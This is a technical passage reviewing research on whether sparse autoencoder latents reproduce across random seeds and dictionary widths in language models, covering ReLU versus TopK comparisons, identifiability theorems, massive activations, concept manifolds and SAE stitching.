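Reconstruction converges much earlier than the latents do. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained, on a scale where 1 means all of it. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on 25 million tokens scored only 0.002 below the one trained on 500 million, even though 83 percent of its latents had no counterpart in the longer-trained SAE. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction stops improving will therefore stop long before the latents have settled.

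These percentages each compare a short run with a long one, so they do not measure agreement between seeds. The runs may also have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). With more than 16,000 latents, that would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were different. If the runs did start from the same weights, a latent that hardly moved during training would count as reproduced, and the percentages could overstate how many latents two different seeds would share.

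### Latents that fire rarely

Song and colleagues compared matched latents from two TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia 160M. Pairs that fired more often had more similar decoder directions on average. The 127 rarest pairs, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had a mean decoder cosine of 0.51. The mean was 0.74 for pairs firing up to 54 times per million, 0.84 for up to about 1,200 and 0.89 for up to about 27,000. The 33 most frequent pairs averaged 0.96.

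Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents fired more often than unstable ones, on an average of 0.44 percent of tokens compared with 0.18 percent. The relationship was uneven in Paulo and Belrose's data. The most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight other SAEs and the rarest had none, but many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical latent that matched in all eight.

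Lim and colleagues tested whether firing frequency predicts which latents are stable. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent fires more often than a randomly chosen unstable one, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.61 for Pythia 70M and 0.49 for GPT-2 small.

Lim and colleagues and Song and colleagues analysed different latents, so their results need not conflict. Lim and colleagues left out any latent that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. The two groups with the lowest agreement in Song and colleagues' data lie entirely below that cut-off. A reasonable reading is that very rare latents are much less reproducible, but that among latents that fire regularly, frequency is a weak predictor of reproducibility.

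### Is ReLU or TopK more reproducible?

In the table of SAE types above, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are the most stable by a wide margin. Paulo and Belrose found the same on GPT-2, including when the SAEs had similar sparsity. They also found high overlap for Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty too but compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

Earlier work on GPT-2 found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that those SAEs were smaller than theirs and used ReLU. Size is probably not the main reason for the difference. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier studies, used ReLU SAEs that started with 46,080 latents, while Paulo and Belrose's GPT-2 SAEs had about 27,600 (36 for each of 768 dimensions).

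Song and colleagues found the opposite order. They trained seven kinds of SAE on Pythia 160M with three seeds each and computed each kind's PW-MCC. TopK scored highest at 0.82, followed by BatchTopK at 0.77 and Gated at 0.74. JumpReLU scored 0.49, and the standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty scored lowest at 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds, TopK again scored highest at 0.79 and the standard SAE lowest at 0.57.

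The next table lists the main results. Its last two columns can be compared within a row, but not between rows that measure different things.

| Study | SAEs compared | What the number measures | TopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 2 on Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | Latents matched by both encoder and decoder in the other SAE | 42% | – |
| Paulo and Belrose | 2 on Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | Same | 30% | – |
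| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, 16,384 latents; ReLU SAEs of the same width | Latents with a decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% | 81% |
| Lim and colleagues | 3 on Pythia 70M, 8,192 latents, $k = 64$ | Latents with a decoder match in both other SAEs | 64% | – |
| Song and colleagues | 3 of each type on Pythia 160M, 16,384 latents | Mean decoder cosine over all latents, paired one-to-one | 0.82 | 0.47 |
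| Song and colleagues | 2 of each type on Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents | Same | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million against 500 million tokens on Gemma 2 2B | Latents matched by both encoder and decoder in the longer run; not a test of seeds | 29% (BatchTopK) | 47% |

For TopK, Song and colleagues' score of 0.82 is compatible with the other results because it is a mean, while the others are percentages. On Pythia 70M, 64 percent of Lim and colleagues' latents were stable, and the mean cosine between a latent and its best match was 0.79. A mean of 0.82 can therefore occur even when a third of the latents fail to reappear reliably.

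The choice of measure can't explain the gap between the ReLU results, though. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, 81 percent of the ReLU latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95 percent of the other runs. Even if every other cosine were zero, the mean highest cosine would be at least $0.81 \times 0.95 \times 0.7 \approx 0.54$. One-to-one pairing could lower this a little, but the true mean is surely well above the minimum. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, which scored 0.47, must therefore have agreed less.

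Latents that rarely or never fire are the most likely reason for the lower agreement. A dead latent gets almost no training signal, so its direction stays close to its random starting point and matches nothing in another run. Song and colleagues found many such latents in their standard and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia 160M, and few in their TopK and Gated SAEs, which also have the higher agreement scores. Gated SAEs score well despite their L1 penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain the lower agreement. If the live latents in the standard SAE agreed as well as those in the TopK SAE, about half of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the mean down to 0.47. That is a large share but plausible, since only about 26,000 of the 46,080 latents in Braun and colleagues' ReLU SAE were still alive after training. In Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, at most 0.6 percent of latents were unstable,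 so hardly any can have been dead. Their training includes an extra loss term that revives dead latents.

Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels for each kind of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so they compared each kind's best score within the range tested, not SAEs of equal sparsity. For TopK on Pythia 160M, the best setting was $k = 20$, the smallest they tried, as expected if agreement falls as $k$ grows. For the standard SAE it was the strongest penalty they tried, so an even stronger one might have scored higher. The SAEs could differ greatly in sparsity, because a penalty doesn't fix the number of active latents. When Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with the same set of penalties, the weakest one left about 1,290 latents active per token. The choice of settings doesn't fully explain the standard SAE's low scores, since its best penalty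 on Gemma was in the middle of the range and it still came last.

Reconstruction quality accounts for part of the advantage that Gerasimov and colleagues found for ReLU. At about 60 active latents per token, the ReLU SAE has a share of stable latents 29 points higher than TopK's, but it explains 6 points less of the variance. When the two reconstruct about equally well (85.6 percent for ReLU and 86.2 percent for TopK), the gap in stable latents is about 15 points, but the ReLU SAE needs 91 active latents to TopK's 32. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK when both explain 90.2 percent of the variance, with 3.8 percent of its latents unstable compared with 11.8 percent for TopK.

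The studies also used different base models. Paulo and Belrose compared SAE types on GPT-2, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. In Song and colleagues' experiments, JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, where it almost tied for second place, so the ranking can change with the model. Ghosh and colleagues found ReLU ahead of BatchTopK on Pythia and Gemma, but they compared against a longer run, so their result can't settle a question about seeds.

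On balance, the evidence suggests that L1-trained ReLU SAEs are the more reproducible kind when few of their latents are dead, though they reconstruct less accurately or are less sparse. A direct test would require training both kinds on the same models, matching them for reconstruction quality, and reporting both the mean cosine and the share of matched latents, excluding dead latents. None of these studies did all of this.

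## Why do different seeds find different latents?

Different seeds find different latents because many dictionaries fit the activations about equally well, and because training can settle on one that is not the best. A theorem in dictionary learning gives conditions under which only one dictionary is possible. Real activations violate these conditions in several ways, and each violation can let the seed affect which latents are found.

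### When only one dictionary is possible

Suppose every activation is exactly $Af$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions of $m$ latents and the code $f$ lists their activations, at most $k$ of them nonzero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if two different codes of this kind never give the same activation:

$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \quad \text{whenever } f \text{ and } f' \text{ each have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

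For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) satisfy the condition for $k = 1$ because no two of them are parallel. They fail it for $k = 2$ because the activation (3, 4) is 5 times the third direction and also 3 times the first plus 4 times the second.

Two codes with $k$ active latents each can involve $2k$ different latents. The condition therefore requires every set of $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states this as the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set, exceeding $2k$. A dictionary wider than the activation cannot meet the condition if $2k$ is larger than the number of dimensions. The SAEs with $k = 256$ on 512-dimensional activations, which hardly agreed at all across seeds, are exactly at this limit, since $2k = 512$.

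Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015 that the spark condition and sufficiently varied data together leave only one dictionary. In the version that Song and colleagues use, there is a set of $N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes $f_1, \dots, f_N$, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, with the following property. If $A$ and $A'$ both have $m$ latents and satisfy the spark condition, and $A'$ can rebuild all the activations $Af_1, \dots, Af_N$ exactly with $k$-sparse codes of its own, then

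$$A' = APD$$

where $P$ only reorders the columns and $D$ only rescales them, so the two are the same dictionary.

Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs, whose codes are $k$-sparse by construction. Their argument also requires that the reconstruction error be close to zero on data that include the theorem's codes, and that the encoder undo the decoder, returning $f$ when given $Af$. The spark condition then follows, because if $Af = Af'$, the encoder receives the same input and must return the same code, so $f = f'$. Any two TopK SAEs that meet these requirements on the same data must have the same dictionary.

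### Where real activations fall short

TopK makes the codes sparse, but it doesn't make each activation a sum of $k$ features. If one token involves 30 features and another involves 100, no single $k$ suits both. TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 with $k = 64$ and 96 different seeds also left about 11 percent of the variance unexplained, and different dictionaries can leave out different parts of it. Most recovery theorems assume that sparse features generated the data, but *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives constraints on optimal dictionaries for data without that structure.

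For 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, the number of codes in the theorem, $N$, has more than 360 digits, while a typical training run uses about a billion tokens. Far fewer than $N$ can be enough in practice. With 16 latents and $k = 3$, $N$ is 940,800, yet Song and colleagues recovered 16 known features almost perfectly from 50,000 activations. On a real model, however, nobody can check whether the data contain the required codes, because the features are unknown. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not proof.

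The variety of the data matters more than the amount for identifying latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) assumes that any two latents sometimes occur apart and that, for each latent, some pair of inputs shares only that latent. If every blue thing in a dataset were square, with the two features always equally strong, the sum of "blue" and "square" would be a single direction, and more data of the same kind could not separate them.

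The directions in the dictionary can also be too similar. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that a $k$-sparse code is unique if every pair of directions has an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. For $k = 64$ the bound is about 0.008. Even in 4,096 dimensions, random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.012, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any dictionary of the usual width. The bound is stricter than necessary because it also covers combinations of latents that never occur. Nelson and colleagues relax it to cover only combinations that do.

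Finally, the theorem compares exact solutions and does not guarantee that training finds one. Nelson and colleagues point out that an SAE's one-step encoder is a poor tool for finding sparse codes even when the right dictionary is known.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out what an SAE does with the earlier arrangement of three feature directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an SAE with exactly the right directions returns 0.3, 0 and 0. They also prove that if features are so rare that at most one is present at a time, an SAE with exactly as many latents as features has a single best solution, which recovers the features.

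Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that their own training procedure, which adjusts each latent's offset to control how often it fires, recovers the true features when the data come from their statistical model. The proof doesn't cover ordinary TopK training on a language model.

### Tests with known features

Song and colleagues measured the effect of width on synthetic activations built from known features. They drew a set of random feature directions, added up $k$ of them with random strengths to make each activation, and trained SAEs from five seeds. Recovery is the mean cosine similarity between the learned directions and the true ones after the best one-to-one pairing. Agreement (PW-MCC) is the same score computed between the directions learned in two training runs.

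| Setting | True features | Latents | $k$ | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching width, TopK | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | About the same |
| Matching width, ReLU with L1 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.63 | About the same |
| Too many latents | 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few latents | 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the width matches the number of features, TopK behaves as the theorem predicts. The ReLU SAE's low score is harder to interpret. Song and colleagues drew the strengths from a Gaussian distribution, so about half of them are negative, but a ReLU SAE's latents can't be negative. With one latent per feature, it can't represent both signs sparsely. The activations also have only eight dimensions, so a random direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with the nearest of 16 others. A score of 0.63 is therefore near what an untrained dictionary would get.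 This test does little to explain why ReLU SAEs agreed better than TopK SAEs in some of the experiments on language models.

With twice as many latents as features, the SAEs find nearly all the features but agree less. Several latents can be good matches for one feature, and different runs learn different ones. Part of the gap between recovery and agreement comes from the scoring, because the recovery score counts only the best 80 of the 160 latents and the agreement score counts all of them. Still, the surplus latents are the ones the runs disagree on, and a researcher can't identify them from a single dictionary.

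When an SAE has a tenth as many latents as there are features, recovery and agreement across runs both fall, most of all for rare features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on 800 features in ten equal groups, the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. The number of latents a group received was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 latents for its 80 features and the rarest gets fewer than two. A dictionary can therefore have nearly enough latents for common features and far too few for rare ones. In a larger test with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, the pairs of latents that fired least also agreed least across runs, as they do on Pythia 160M.

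### Two dictionaries for the same space

Even when the width is right, the same activations may have two equally sparse descriptions. Suppose four features point along the axes of a four-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. A second dictionary has these directions:

$$\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right),\quad \left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right),\quad \left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right),\quad \left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)$$

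They also have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so both dictionaries span the whole space. But the cosine between any direction in the first and any direction in the second is ½ or −½, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two dictionaries share no latents.

Whether sparsity favours one of them depends on the activations:

| Activation | Code in the first dictionary | Code in the second dictionary |
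|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |

If the features occur one at a time, as in the first row, the first dictionary is sparser, with one active latent instead of four and an L1 penalty of 4 instead of 8. If the first two features always occur together at equal strength, as in the second row, both dictionaries use the same number of latents and have the same L1 penalty. Once the strengths differ, the first dictionary is sparser again. The activation (3, 1, 0, 0) needs two latents in the first dictionary and four in the second, where its code is 2, 2, 1, 1.

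A TopK SAE can miss even a clear difference. With $k = 4$, both dictionaries rebuild every row exactly, so both have a loss of zero. TopK training favours the sparser description only when the extra latents take up places that the SAE needs for something else. An L1 penalty always favours the code with the smaller sum. (For some activations, such as (0, 4, 0, 0), the second dictionary needs negative coefficients, so a real SAE would also need the opposite directions.)

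Two SAEs can also have the same dictionary and still give different codes. If the dictionary in this example contained all eight directions, one encoder could describe (2, 2, 0, 0) with two latents from the first set and another could use two from the second. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs.

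### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this ambiguity in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. Individual unstable latents almost never reappear, but the region of activation space they occupy does. They trained a linear classifier to identify one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds. Its F1 score was between 0.67 and 0.73, where a perfect classifier would score 1 and labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs nearly as well as for its own.

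Unstable latents occupy a region with fewer dimensions than stable latents do. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills, of equally large sets of stable and unstable latents. It was about 80 percent of the 768 dimensions for stable latents and 59 to 65 percent for unstable ones, so the unstable region still has some 450 to 500 dimensions. Changing the basis of a space that large usually leaves no latent with a recognisable counterpart. The cosine in the four-dimensional example is $1/\sqrt{4}$, or ½, and the corresponding value in 450 dimensions is $1/\sqrt{450}$, or about 0.05.

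To show that a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eighty in unrelated directions and twenty in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at strength 1. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty unrelated features nearly perfectly, but latents for the twenty in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. About half of the activations contained two or more features from the plane, and an SAE can rebuild their sum just as well from other directions in the plane.

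Gerasimov and colleagues then estimated the twenty true directions from the SAE's errors, put the estimates into the decoder, froze them and retrained the encoder. Explained variance did not improve. The estimates were approximate, but the result suggests that the reconstruction loss does little to push an SAE toward the true features.

A different choice of basis within the plane can't fully explain the result of this test, though. At the 0.7 threshold, a latent in the plane matches about a quarter of the directions in it. If another run had scattered twenty latents around the plane at random, the chance of at least one match would exceed 99 percent. Only a quarter of the latents reappear, so many of them must point partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can produce instability and do not claim that it produces every unstable latent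 in a language model.

### Breaking the tie with a penalty

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced a tie between SAE solutions in real models to massive activations, a cause they could remove. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at a few token positions. Because of them, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested. This direction is the same for every seed, but a TopK SAE can rebuild it exactly in infinitely many ways.

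Suppose an activation is $a$ times the dominant direction $v$. One latent along $v$ reconstructs it exactly with a latent activation of $a$. So do two latents at 60 degrees to $v$ on opposite sides, each with a latent activation of $a$, because their components perpendicular to $v$ cancel. Another seed can reconstruct it equally well with such a pair in a perpendicular plane through $v$, and the cosine between a latent in one pair and a latent in the other is ¼. Delisle and Tan prove that for any similarity threshold, however low, there are two exact solutions where the similarity between any active latent in one and any active latent in the other is below the threshold.

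The trained SAEs split the direction in this way. Each dictionary contained 38 to 106 latents that pointed partly along it, about 1 percent of the latents that fired. At most 2.6 percent of these partly aligned latents had a counterpart in another run. In five of the dictionaries, one or two latents pointed mostly along the direction, and these reappeared in every run.

An L1 penalty should break the tie in favor of the single latent, because its total activation is $a$ and the pair's is $2a$. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and looked at the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model's predictions most, almost all of which were these partial latents. The share with a counterpart in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent.

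Massive activations explain only a small part of the disagreement between seeds. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, between 44 and 68 percent of all latents had counterparts across seeds, about the same as before. On GPT-2 the share fell from 46.6 to 44.3 percent.

The penalty also helped elsewhere in the dictionary. On GPT-2 with the dominant direction removed, it raised the share of all latents with a counterpart from 44.3 to 57.8 percent without worsening reconstruction. On Pythia 1.4B, with two seeds and the direction left in, a stronger penalty raised the share from 62.5 to 79.4 percent, while the error outside the dominant direction grew by about 3 percent. Tripling that penalty raised the share to 87.6 percent, but that error was 20 percent higher than without a penalty, and about 50 latents were active per token instead of 64. Since the gains before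 tripling barely worsened reconstruction, a substantial part of the disagreement between TopK SAEs must come from near-ties.

This is also the best available explanation for why ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty often agree better across seeds than TopK SAEs. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate. Across eight models, Delisle and Tan found counterparts for 69 to 85 percent of latents in the ReLU SAEs and 46 to 66 percent in the TopK SAEs.

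The starting weights matter as well. When Delisle and Tan started one latent of each TopK SAE along the dominant direction and let training move it, the typical number of partial latents fell from 65 to one, and 68 percent of the 50 most important latents had counterparts. Reconstruction outside the dominant direction got worse, with the unexplained share rising from 14.9 to 16.5 percent. Gradient descent therefore reached different solutions from different starting points, and the more reproducible solution had the higher loss.

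### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts may have no single direction for an SAE to find. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose activations lie on curved, low-dimensional shapes, called manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie on a circle, years on a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation along the shape from one day to the next changes the model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

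An SAE can represent such a shape with a few latents that span the space containing it and are all active everywhere on it. It can also use latents that each cover one stretch, as when a separate latent fires for each day. In data that Bhalla and colleagues generated from 48 known shapes, a small $k$ split shapes among unrelated latents, an intermediate $k$ gave compact groups, and a large $k$ spread each shape over many redundant latents.

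SAEs trained on Llama came closest to the last pattern. To represent years, most of them learned some latents for the final digit, active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Rebuilding a shape took many more latents than the shape has dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this freedom explains seed dependence, since several bases or tilings can represent the same shape equally well. Their evidence is indirect because they compared about 25 SAEs of different types, widths and sparsity levels, not SAEs that differed only in seed. Decoder directions aligned weakly across these SAEs, but latent activations aligned strongly on inputs taken from a single shape. This result fits their argument, but also the simpler view that different types of SAE divide the same information differently.

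Geometry limits how many unmatched latents a simple shape can produce. Suppose one SAE covers a circle of hues with twelve latents 30 degrees apart, and another SAE's twelve latents are shifted by 15 degrees. Every latent then has a neighbour in the other dictionary with a cosine of 0.97, so a cosine test counts all twelve as matched, even though they respond to somewhat different hues. A circle produces unmatched latents only if the SAEs cover it with very few latents or combine it with other concepts. Shapes that fill more dimensions leave more room for disagreement. Manifolds may therefore do more to change what matched latents respond to than to create unmatched ones.

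### Latents in crowded regions

Lim and colleagues found that stable latents tend to have closer neighbours than unstable ones. They had expected the opposite, as one might if freedom within a subspace causes instability. They defined a latent's crowding as its mean cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. On Pythia 70M with $k = 64$, a stable latent was more crowded than an unstable one 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for firing frequency and 50 percent for chance. On GPT-2 the figure for crowding was 70 percent.

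Lim and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run must represent, while isolated latents are artifacts of the random starting weights. The second is that a crowded region may be a subspace that every run covers densely, so each latent has a neighbour with similarity above 0.7 whether or not the two are the same latent.

They rejected the accidental-match explanation based on the activation check described earlier. The median correlation between a stable latent and its best match was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of latents and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. When they also required a correlation of at least 0.5 for a match, the stable latents were just as predictable.

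That is convincing for stable latents, but it does not refute the subspace account of unstable ones, because Lim and colleagues checked latents that have matches, while Gerasimov and colleagues describe latents that have none. A subspace with fewer dimensions is also not necessarily more crowded. In the GPT-2 SAEs, about 1,600 unstable latents occupy roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, or about three per dimension. The roughly 8,500 stable latents can occupy at most 768 dimensions, so there are at least eleven per dimension.

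Other statistics in Lim and colleagues' data point towards the importance explanation. How much a latent reduces the reconstruction error when it fires predicts stability almost as well as crowding (80 percent), and so does its average activation (78 percent). All six statistics they tried reach 87 percent together, and 84 percent without crowding. Replacing a latent that greatly reduces the error would raise the loss substantially, so training from any seed is likely to arrive at it. A latent that contributes little can change direction with hardly any effect on the loss, so its final position depends more on where it started. Crowding might be partly a by-product of this, since a latent that training has barely moved from its random starting direction will have few close neighbours.

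## What happens to latents when the dictionary is made wider?

Widening a dictionary replaces some broad latents with several narrower ones and adds latents for things the narrower dictionary missed. Unlike a new seed, a new width changes which dictionary has the lowest loss, so even a perfect training procedure would return different latents at different widths.

### Finer latents and new latents

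When Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionary to 4,096 latents, a single base64 latent split into three that together covered the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so no digit follows a token made of a single digit. The third latent fired on strings that encoded ordinary ASCII text, a pattern they found only after decoding the strings.

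Finer latents can also have different effects on the model's output. A broad latent that fired on "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A finer one for machine-learning text raised "dataset" and "classifier" instead. The latents did not form a simple tree, because latents at one width could both split and merge to form those at the next.

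In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained much wider SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model. Leask and colleagues point out that a larger SAE in that work had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent, which doesn't look like splitting. If widening adds concepts as well as splitting latents, a narrow dictionary leaves some concepts out and is not just the coarse summary that Bricken and colleagues conjectured.

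### How SAE stitching works

To tell additions from splits, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one trained on the same activations, a procedure they call SAE stitching. Each latent keeps its own encoder row and decoder direction, so stitching needs no retraining. If $A$ is the set of latents kept from the narrow SAE and $B$ is the set taken from the wide one, the stitched reconstruction is

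$$\hat{x} = \alpha\,b_{\text{narrow}} + (1-\alpha)\,b_{\text{wide}} + \sum_{i\in A} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j\in B} f_j(x)\,d_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The first two terms blend the fixed vectors that the two decoders add to every reconstruction. These vectors are almost identical in SAEs trained on the same activations, so blending them has little effect on the reconstruction.

The basic test, also used to set the 0.7 threshold, is to add one latent from the wide SAE to the whole narrow dictionary and measure the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if the latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacked.

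Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so Leask and colleagues classify each latent in the wide SAE by its highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the narrow SAE. Latents below a threshold are novel latents and can be added to the narrow dictionary. The rest are reconstruction latents, which have to replace narrow latents. To decide which ones, Leask and colleagues link every narrow latent to every wide latent whose cosine similarity with it is above the threshold, then replace all the narrow latents in each connected group with all the wide ones at once. A simple split is a group with one narrow latent and several wide ones.

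In this toy example, the narrow SAE has a single latent with direction (1, 0), and its activation equals the first entry of $x$. For each $x$, the wide SAE has a latent that reconstructs $x$ exactly.

| Activation $x$ | Narrow reconstruction | Squared error | Direction of wide latent | Cosine with (1, 0) | Error after adding | Error after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (4, 0) | 9 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 16 | 0 |
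| (3, 4) | (3, 0) | 16 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | (0, 0) | 25 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, adding the wide latent gives (8, 3), which counts the 4 twice and increases the error. In the second row, the wide latent repeats the 3 but also supplies the missing 4, so the error falls. Only the third latent is entirely new, sharing nothing with the narrow one.

Adding a latent helps in this example whenever its cosine is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, which is very close to the threshold for GPT-2. Real activations involve dozens of latents at once, so the threshold can vary, and on Gemma 2 2B it was nearer 0.4.

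### Why novel latents make a dictionary incomplete

Leask and colleagues stitched SAEs from their GPT-2 series, which has eight dictionaries trained on the residual stream at layer 8, each twice as wide as the last, starting at 768 latents. They also stitched two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In the second-narrowest GPT-2 SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43 percent) had no close counterpart in the narrowest.

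Seed differences can explain only a small part of this. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same width, 94 percent of the latents had a counterpart above the same threshold.

One of the 657 novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the narrower SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. Leask and colleagues compared the reconstruction errors of both SAEs on tokens where this latent was active and on tokens where it was not:

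| SAE | Error when the latent is inactive | Error when it is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs reconstruct these tokens less accurately, but the error increases twice as much for the SAE without the latent. The average over all 657 novel latents shows a similar pattern.

Adding the novel latents from the wider dictionary to the narrower one lowered the error by almost 10 percent, which is evidence that the narrower dictionary is incomplete. If its latents already covered everything in the wider one more coarsely, adding wide latents would mostly duplicate existing ones and raise the error. The wider SAE's error is 18 percent below the narrower one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the gain from doubling the width.

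Most of the rest must come from replacing latents that the narrower SAE already had in some form. Leask and colleagues moved from 768 to 12,288 latents in four doublings, adding the novel latents at each stage and then swapping the groups. Adding latents raised the number active per token, while swapping usually lowered it, because the wider SAE describes the same content with fewer active latents. Both steps reduced the error on average. In their breakdown by group, however, swapping generally increased the error, so its average improvement presumably comes from a minority of groups with large gains.

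The count of 657 depends on the threshold. Shi and colleagues point out that the cosines vary continuously and that the threshold imposes the division. A latent's highest cosine is also an imperfect predictor of whether adding it helps. A latent just below the threshold is partly new and partly a repetition, like the second row of the toy example. The 657 latents are therefore evidence that something is missing, but not that 657 separate concepts are missing.

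Because decoder cosine ignores activations, it can also make a split look like a set of perfect matches. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised split in which several narrow latents divide a broad latent's tokens among them but keep its direction. Each narrow latent has a decoder cosine of 1 with the broad latent, but their activation cosine is the square root of the share of the broad latent's total squared activation that falls on the narrow latent's tokens. If four narrow latents have equal shares, each has an activation cosine of 0.5 with the broad latent, and if nine do, it is 0.33.

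Suvorikova and colleagues distribute each latent's squared activation over its counterparts in the other dictionary, rather than giving a yes-or-no match. In the idealised split, each narrow latent receives exactly its share. The result is less clean in a full dictionary, where all latents compete for counterparts. Bricken and colleagues handled the same problem more simply. They compared the two latents' activations only on the tokens where one of them fires, did this for each latent in turn, and took the higher score. A narrow latent that perfectly copies part of a broad one then scores 1.

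### Why the objective favours splitting

Suppose a network represents mathematical text with one direction and adds a second direction for algebra or a third for geometry, all perpendicular and of length one. A dictionary with a latent for each direction needs two active latents on an algebra token, each with an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A dictionary with one latent for "mathematics and algebra" and another for "mathematics and geometry" reconstructs the same token with a single latent, whose activation is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about 1.41.

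The second dictionary reconstructs equally well with a lower penalty and one fewer latent. It has no latent for mathematics in general, even though the network still represents all these tokens as mathematical. A dictionary with room for only one latent on the subject cannot split it this way, and the best single latent points mostly along the direction that algebra and geometry share. A broad latent can therefore appear in a narrow dictionary and vanish from a wider one. In a TopK SAE, the split frees a place among the $k$ active latents instead of lowering a penalty.

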